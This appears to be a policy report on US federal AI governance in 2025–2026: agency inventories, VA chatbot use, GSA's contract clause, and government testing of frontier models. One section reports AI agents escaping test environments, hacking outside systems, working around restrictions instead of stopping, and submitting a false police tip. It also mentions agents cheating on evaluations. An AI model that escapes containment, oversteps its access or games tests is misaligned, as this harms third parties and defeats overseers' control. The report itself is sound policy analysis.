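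The inventory is a poor guide to how people use chatbots. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify on a form that they used off-the-shelf AI instead of listing each use, except for high-impact uses. Thousands of employees could therefore use ChatGPT for many different tasks without the inventory listing each one.

This also makes it hard to say what share of federal AI is generative. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 generative uses among 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, or about a quarter. In 2023 the count was 32 of 571, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). No comparable figure appears to exist for 2025.

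Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12 percent, as high-impact, including 215 at the VA. In 2024, about 16 percent of uses carried the older "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" labels. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for uses that OMB's rules presume are high-impact but that the agency determined are not.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all. That test would be harder to evade but would also cover many uses where the AI makes little difference to the outcome.

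### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards such as testing, impact assessments and appeals in place for their high-impact uses of AI, or to stop those uses. The deadline had no provision for extensions.

OMB does not appear to have published overall compliance figures. The fullest public account is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies.

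| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| VA | Reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
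| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| HHS, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |

The missing updates matter most at Homeland Security, where officers use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

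FedScoop found one waiver. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the department had listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register compiled from the agencies' own lists, shows only 16 AI uses for which agencies reported an appeal process. The true number may be higher, because the register marks blank fields as "not stated".

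GAO said the Small Business Administration had "not consistently" followed the reporting rules, according to FedScoop. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, although Congress had made publication mandatory in 2022.

### How a chatbot escapes the high-impact label

The two uses that the Energy Department relabeled were Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. General tools like these are hard to classify because OMB's safeguards depend on what an agency does with AI, but agencies buy and list products. Employees may use Copilot almost entirely for emails and meeting notes, so the agency can reasonably say that the product is not high-impact. If one employee relies on it to decide whether an experiment is safe, that use needs the safeguards but may go unnoticed.

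In the best-documented example, VA clinicians can enter patient information into two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department's inspector general examined both in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Reviewers looked at 135 prompts that employees had shared with each other and classed 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient information.

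The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. The agency rated the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards, including testing before deployment. It did not apply them to the chatbots, even though most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar tasks.

VA officials compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text. A doctor who reads a chatbot's summary may have no reason to suspect that it leaves out an allergy.

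The inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the AI made things up at a rate of 1.5 percent. Of those errors, 44 percent could have affected a diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information. The study did not test the VA's chatbots, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

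The VA would have had trouble detecting harm to patients from AI errors. Reviewers searched its patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI errors and medical records did not show whether AI had helped write them.

One official told the reviewers that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This is close to the wording of M-25-21, in which OMB tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and to protect people from high-impact AI. The VA followed the instruction to remove obstacles more closely than the instruction to protect people.

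The VA accepted the inspector general's three recommendations, one of them only "in principle". It plans to define how staff may use general chatbots in clinical work, test the tools for that work, monitor them and track AI-related incidents. It aims to do this by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline. This plan is more practical than rating every chatbot as high-impact, which would require the VA to assess thousands of trivial uses.

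The inspector general's own team used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts for the review. The team checked the results against the originals and concluded that the use was not high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for its findings. That seems right because the team did check, but a clinician who signs a chatbot's note after a quick glance could give the same justification for the same label.

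### GSA's draft contract clause

OMB's rules bind agencies, which have to get the necessary information and cooperation from their suppliers. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA proposed a standard clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft clause would have overridden a developer's usage policy wherever the two conflicted.

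The clause for civilian purchases gave the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the developer's "discretionary policies". These terms were close to what the Defense Department had demanded from Anthropic.

A developer's policy might prohibit using its model to rank people by their political posts. Under the draft, the developer could not use a filter to block a request for such a ranking from an agency with legal authority to make one. But GSA also wrote that developers would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, so a refusal that came from the model's training could probably remain. Two developers with the same policy would therefore have been treated differently, depending on whether they enforced it through a filter or through training.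 An agency and its supplier could also agree to change the license terms for a particular order.

Under the data terms, the government would own everything employees typed, everything the AI produced and any custom version of the model. Suppliers could not use this material to train other models or to guide their marketing or business strategy. They had to keep it separate from other customers' data, limit and log any human access, and delete it when the contract ended. Agencies had reason to want such terms, since GAO found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in the use of AI.

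The draft limited suppliers to American AI with no components that foreign companies had made or controlled, whereas OMB had only told agencies to favor American products. Read literally, the draft could have excluded an American model because it contained one piece of foreign open-source software.

Under the draft, an agency could also run its own automated tests of a deployed model at any time, for truthfulness, safety and bias. Suppliers would have to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. They would also have to report any change that materially weakened the model's safeguards within seven days of identifying it. These terms went further than M-26-04, which relies mostly on developers' own documents. They would also have restored some of the advance notice of new models that agencies were losing under FedRAMP's new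 rules.

### Objections and the final version

Companies objected strongly. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed adding the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a revised draft that applied only to language models that process government data, as the law firm PilieroMazza explained. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for federal contractors, welcomed a narrower license and a more flexible approach to foreign ownership (PSC, 2026), but still thought some obligations were unworkable for companies that publish their models' weights.

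Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major complaints about the June draft, including its effect on open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also objected to the principles, which GSA could not simply ignore because they came from Trump's order against "woke AI".

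GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual purchasing regulation that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. The main changes below come from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that agencies buy or that contractors use in their work for them | Language models that agencies buy; contractors' internal tools are generally exempt |
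| Political neutrality | The AI must be "neutral, nonpartisan" | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors need not apply the foreign-control rules to fully open models or open-source components |
| Government testing | At any time | The government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Suspending a model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
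| Supplier's liability for removal costs | "Reasonable" costs | At most 25 percent of the order |

The exemption for open models is narrow. To qualify, a developer must publish its training data and code as well as its weights, and many companies that release their weights keep the rest private.

The clause took effect on October 19, but contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

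Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final version left less opportunity for political pressure on suppliers, though officials could still interpret "objectivity" broadly. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing models for bias but worried that the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could cover whatever an administration disliked. The new power to suspend a model at any time adds to this concern, because an agency no longer has to restore the model after the supplier fixes a problem.

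It is less clear what happened to the "any lawful" license and the limit on refusals. Will's account of the final changes mentions neither. According to Wiley, the final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service. If the broad license also survived, a developer's usage policy could have little force in a civilian contract.

### Claude in civilian agencies

Agencies listed Claude in 25 uses in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and HHS, according to GovExec. They listed versions of Microsoft's Copilot in 102. The Claude count is probably too low, since agencies did not have to list each use of off-the-shelf software.

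It is unclear how many of the 25 uses agencies had ended by the time a court blocked Trump's ban in late March, or which models they used instead. Agencies had alternatives because GSA had already negotiated cheap access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Moving an employee from one chatbot to another is also much easier than replacing a model inside targeting software.

It is also unclear whether any civilian agency returned to Claude after the court's final judgment on August 27. Anthropic's one-dollar price, offered in August 2025, was for up to a year, so a returning agency might have had to pay much more. A manager might also hesitate to choose a company that the president had publicly threatened.

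### The second phase of OneGov

In September 2026, GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI to follow the one-dollar offer. Agencies would get a 50 percent discount on ChatGPT models for 27 months, from October 1 through December 2028. The agreement is open to all three branches of the federal government and to state, local and tribal governments.

Agencies now pay for what they use, with no access fee or minimum order. OpenAI charges for both input and output by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, called this the "next logical step" for agencies that had tried the tools and were building them into regular work.

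Unlike a one-dollar subscription, usage-based pricing gives managers a reason to ask which tasks are worth paying for. It also makes costs harder to predict. A model can summarize a long report after reading it once, but an agent that rereads the report at each of 20 steps could cost about 20 times as much. A tight budget could also discourage employees from running a second query to check an answer.

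Agencies should have learned something from the trial year about which uses were worthwhile. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had recommended in April that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. GSA's announcement instead credited OneGov's AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many might not have bought as many subscriptions at full price.

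The agreement includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, which the announcement described as a way to protect government data. If these terms match the final clause, agencies can also test ChatGPT themselves, suspend it, and expect notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens its safeguards. GSA did not announce a minimum accuracy or any test that a new model must pass before agencies use it.

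Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence*, citing a document outlining the deal, reported that the deal limits access to environments with FedRAMP security authorization. But GSA said only that the discount includes models in those environments.

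## Government testing of the most capable models, April to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The White House, the Commerce Department and Congress spent the rest of the year arguing over how the government should review such models. They produced several new arrangements, but none requires a model to pass a test before a federal agency uses it.

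### Who used Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Westword, the White House objected when the company wanted to give more organizations access.

A court had blocked President Trump's ban on Anthropic in March, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was still looking for ways to let agencies get around the ban and use Anthropic's Mythos model. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the only agency whose use of Mythos is publicly known in any detail. It is unclear which civilian agencies gained access.

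*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reported that the NSA was using Mythos to patch the Pentagon's own systems and, according to current and former officials, testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. Both uses require much the same skill, since a model has to find a flaw before anyone can fix or exploit it. The risks differ, because a mistake in a foreign network could expose an operation or damage a system that civilians depend on.

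In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called models like Mythos "cyber weapons" and said their makers had to be careful with them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael had spent the winter objecting to Anthropic's limits on military use. The two positions are compatible if he wanted companies to restrict public use of their models and the government alone to set the limits on military use.

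The administration also showed that it could stop a release without any testing law. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. The restriction was aimed at foreigners, including some who had built Mythos. White House officials also asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to partners they had approved. Anthropic called the government's action overblown and technically unfounded, and OpenAI called the approach unsustainable. Both disputes ended with the companies releasing their models widely.

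In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These restrictions applied to outside customers and did not set a standard that a model had to meet before the government used it.

### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after public release, including on classified systems. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

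Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This helps measure danger, because a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be capable of planning one, and someone who gets past the refusal can use that ability. But the results are less informative about the version that federal employees use, which has its safeguards in place. An agency would need a separate test to find out how often that version misreads a document or refuses a legitimate request.

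The agreements are voluntary. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, but the announcement did not require CAISI to send its results to the officials who buy or authorize AI systems. The announcement described "voluntary product improvements" as an expected result of the testing and did not mention any power to block a deployment.

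The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website within days. Gold's sources said the White House had asked to have it removed because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, which would have made it harder to share results with other agencies.

CAISI had about 30 employees and a budget of less than $15 million a year. Its British counterpart had three times as many staff. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI, instead. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone outside government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and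 might leak it.

In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its job is still to make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

CAISI's independence was less certain by then. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Closer contact with the White House could bring a worrying result to someone with the power to act on it. It could also pressure staff to soften a result that embarrassed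 the administration or a company it favored, and outsiders cannot check for that if the center does not publish its research.

### The June executive order

The White House had considered going beyond voluntary testing. In the spring, the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed a plan to put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI that federal, state and local governments deployed. Sources told Axios the plan was fairly far along. It was the closest the administration is known to have come to requiring a test before government use.

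Accounts of the draft executive order differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes an earlier draft with 90 days of mandatory testing. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the draft that the White House shelved in late May "nearly identical" to the final order. The two articles may be describing different drafts.

The order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made testing voluntary and gave officials 60 days to set up the process:

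1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose partners who will get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

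Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order does not name CAISI and only requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license for developing or releasing models. As a buyer, the government could still require a test before using a model itself, but the order does not require one. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies get access to covered frontier models for cyber defense, without making access depend on test results.

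Three days later, Trump's national security memorandum put more emphasis on speed, giving defense and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their purchasing processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

### The private framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and explained it to companies on August 4. It did not publish the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed.

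According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Results from testing a nearly finished model apply to the version people will use, but the developer has little time to fix a serious problem.

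*U.S. military wants AI dominance* reports that the administration told companies it would check whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, break into classified systems or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons. These checks go beyond the hacking tests in the June order. Like the government's 2024 tests, they measure what someone could do with a model, not how reliable its answers are.

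The framework excludes open models, which users can download and alter. An executive from one of the briefed companies said this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies in the Defense Department's May agreements for classified networks, make open models that could enter federal systems without the framework's review.

A coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favored the big companies that had read the rules. The framework had not been published by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A Semafor columnist wrote that nobody would trust secret safety tests for drugs or cars, but thought the government had little to hide yet because the testing methods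 barely existed.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass questions it had seen, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry officials. But the government could publish the rules for who reviews the results and what happens when a model does badly without revealing any test questions.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. They promised independent audits, as well as internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no means of enforcing it.

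The table compares these arrangements with an assessment that Congress has required of the Defense Department.

| Arrangement | Is it voluntary for developers? | When does testing happen? | Who sees the results? | Can a bad result block federal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Yes | Before and after public release | CAISI and participating evaluators; companies may use findings to improve products | The announcement gives no such power |
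| June order and August framework | Yes | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials from several offices; developers "as appropriate" | The order gives no such power; the framework is not public |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Yes | No public schedule | A board committee sees internal progress reports; access to audits is unclear | No announced enforcement |
| Defense Department assessments under the fiscal 2026 defense law | The law binds the department | By January 2028, for major systems | The department, which also briefs Congress on milestones | The law sets no passing score |

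An agency can still refuse to buy or authorize a model after seeing a bad test result, but none of the three 2026 arrangements is known to require anyone to send that result to the official making the decision.

### Models that left their test environments

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was the third major developer to report such an incident. A contractor's mistake had given Meta's model internet access during a hacking test, and the model broke into an outside company's systems and made unauthorized changes.

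Such tests are risky because they often require a model to break into a computer system. If the practice network has an opening to the internet, the model may continue the task on a real company's computers. Gold noted that, unlike laboratories that handle viruses or radioactive material, AI companies had no established safety standards for this work.

More incidents followed in the autumn. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of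 stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

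These incidents happened during the developers' own testing and internal use, so a government review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent many of them. Government inspectors could instead check the test environment, but neither the June order nor the known parts of the August framework provides for this.

The publicly known federal response was limited. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said after OpenAI's disclosure in July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The June order had already required the August framework, so its completion is not evidence of a response. The September commitment addressed models that hack other systems, but it relied on the companies to control them. It is unclear whether the agencies whose websites Claude had acted on changed anything,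 or whether any agency changed how it tests or uses the companies' models.

Meanwhile, federal use of OpenAI's products kept growing. ChatGPT Mil opened to defense personnel on August 31, and GSA announced a 27-month deal with the company in September. This was not necessarily reckless, because security testers had looked for ways the model could escape from ChatGPT Mil's environment, and the product could not access email or connect to other software. The incidents are much more relevant to agents that can act on a network by themselves, which the Defense Department was also developing.

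### What Congress has required and proposed

Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in early August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The criticism fits that summer's events. The government had restricted Mythos through export controls while the NSA relied on it, and had asked companies to volunteer for reviews whose rules it would not publish. Gold reported that some people in Washington defended the approach as flexible, because rules for such a fast-changing technology could soon be out of date.

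Days after OpenAI's July disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let US officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. Such an order could limit the damage from an escape, but the bill would not require a test before an agency adopted a model.

Congress had already gone further for the Defense Department in the fiscal 2026 defense law, which requires a team led by the department's AI office to write a standard framework for assessing AI models' performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use, so the same model could face a harder test for targeting than for processing travel forms. This addresses a gap left by security authorizations.

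The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Developers will have replaced today's models several times by then. Basumallik and colleagues also pointed out that "major" means a system with at least 500 users a year. A model that helps 50 officers choose targets might therefore not need an assessment, even though a chatbot that thousands use for memos would.

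The same law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the special review of an autonomous weapon, but does not let Congress stop the weapon.

The proposed defense bill for fiscal 2027 contains stronger provisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes these main requirements:

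- Operators must be able to supervise a covered system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon's independent testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- The department must keep a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

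The bill would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so a future defense secretary could not simply cancel it. The nuclear ban resembles one that was in the October 2024 framework but not in Trump's June memorandum. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

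The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI. Its bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The testing requirement could be hard to carry out, because the department's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, and Hegseth has already halved its staff.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The pending bill would reportedly also protect domestic companies from receiving a supply-chain designation because they declined contract terms, though the department could still refuse to buy from them.

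*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. There is no public sign that a final version had become law by early December, so negotiators could still weaken or remove any of these provisions.

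### Test before use, or during it?

One reason to field models quickly is that a new model may find flaws that its predecessor missed, and those flaws stay open to attackers while the model is being tested. Some US officials believe the country is only about six months ahead of China in AI, and 90 days of mandatory testing would use up half of that lead. Real use also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. An agency can begin with a small group and low-risk tasks, watch for errors and expand only if the model does well.

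The argument about China is a weaker objection to testing models for federal use than to testing every release. A developer could keep improving its models and selling them to businesses while one agency finished its checks. The delay would affect the agency's own work, and it could be short if testers had the tasks and passing scores ready before a model arrived. A Pentagon official, speaking about fielding speed, said the department had integrated a Gemini model in four days. A standard set of tests could run in a similar time.

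The argument for a required test is strongest where an agency cannot undo a mistake. Monitoring can help improve later models, but it cannot reverse a strike or recover a leaked secret. Monitoring also works only if someone notices the error, and Claude's false police tip took two months to come to light. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, told Gold that frontier models should be treated as dangerous materials and need government testing standards.

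A model can do well on a required test and still do badly in real use, and CAISI has written on its research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations. With about 30 employees, the center could not examine every combination of model and federal task. Requiring it to test every use in advance would either cause long delays or reduce the test to a formality.

Agencies could avoid much of this by requiring a test only when a model can act on other systems or influence decisions that are hard to reverse. They could instead try out an ordinary writing assistant with a small group of users. Before an agency used an agent with access to a classified network, tests would have to show that the agent stayed within its instructions, stopped when told to and made few enough errors on the task. The agency would need to set those standards before testing began, and someone other than the program's manager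 would need the authority to refuse approval.
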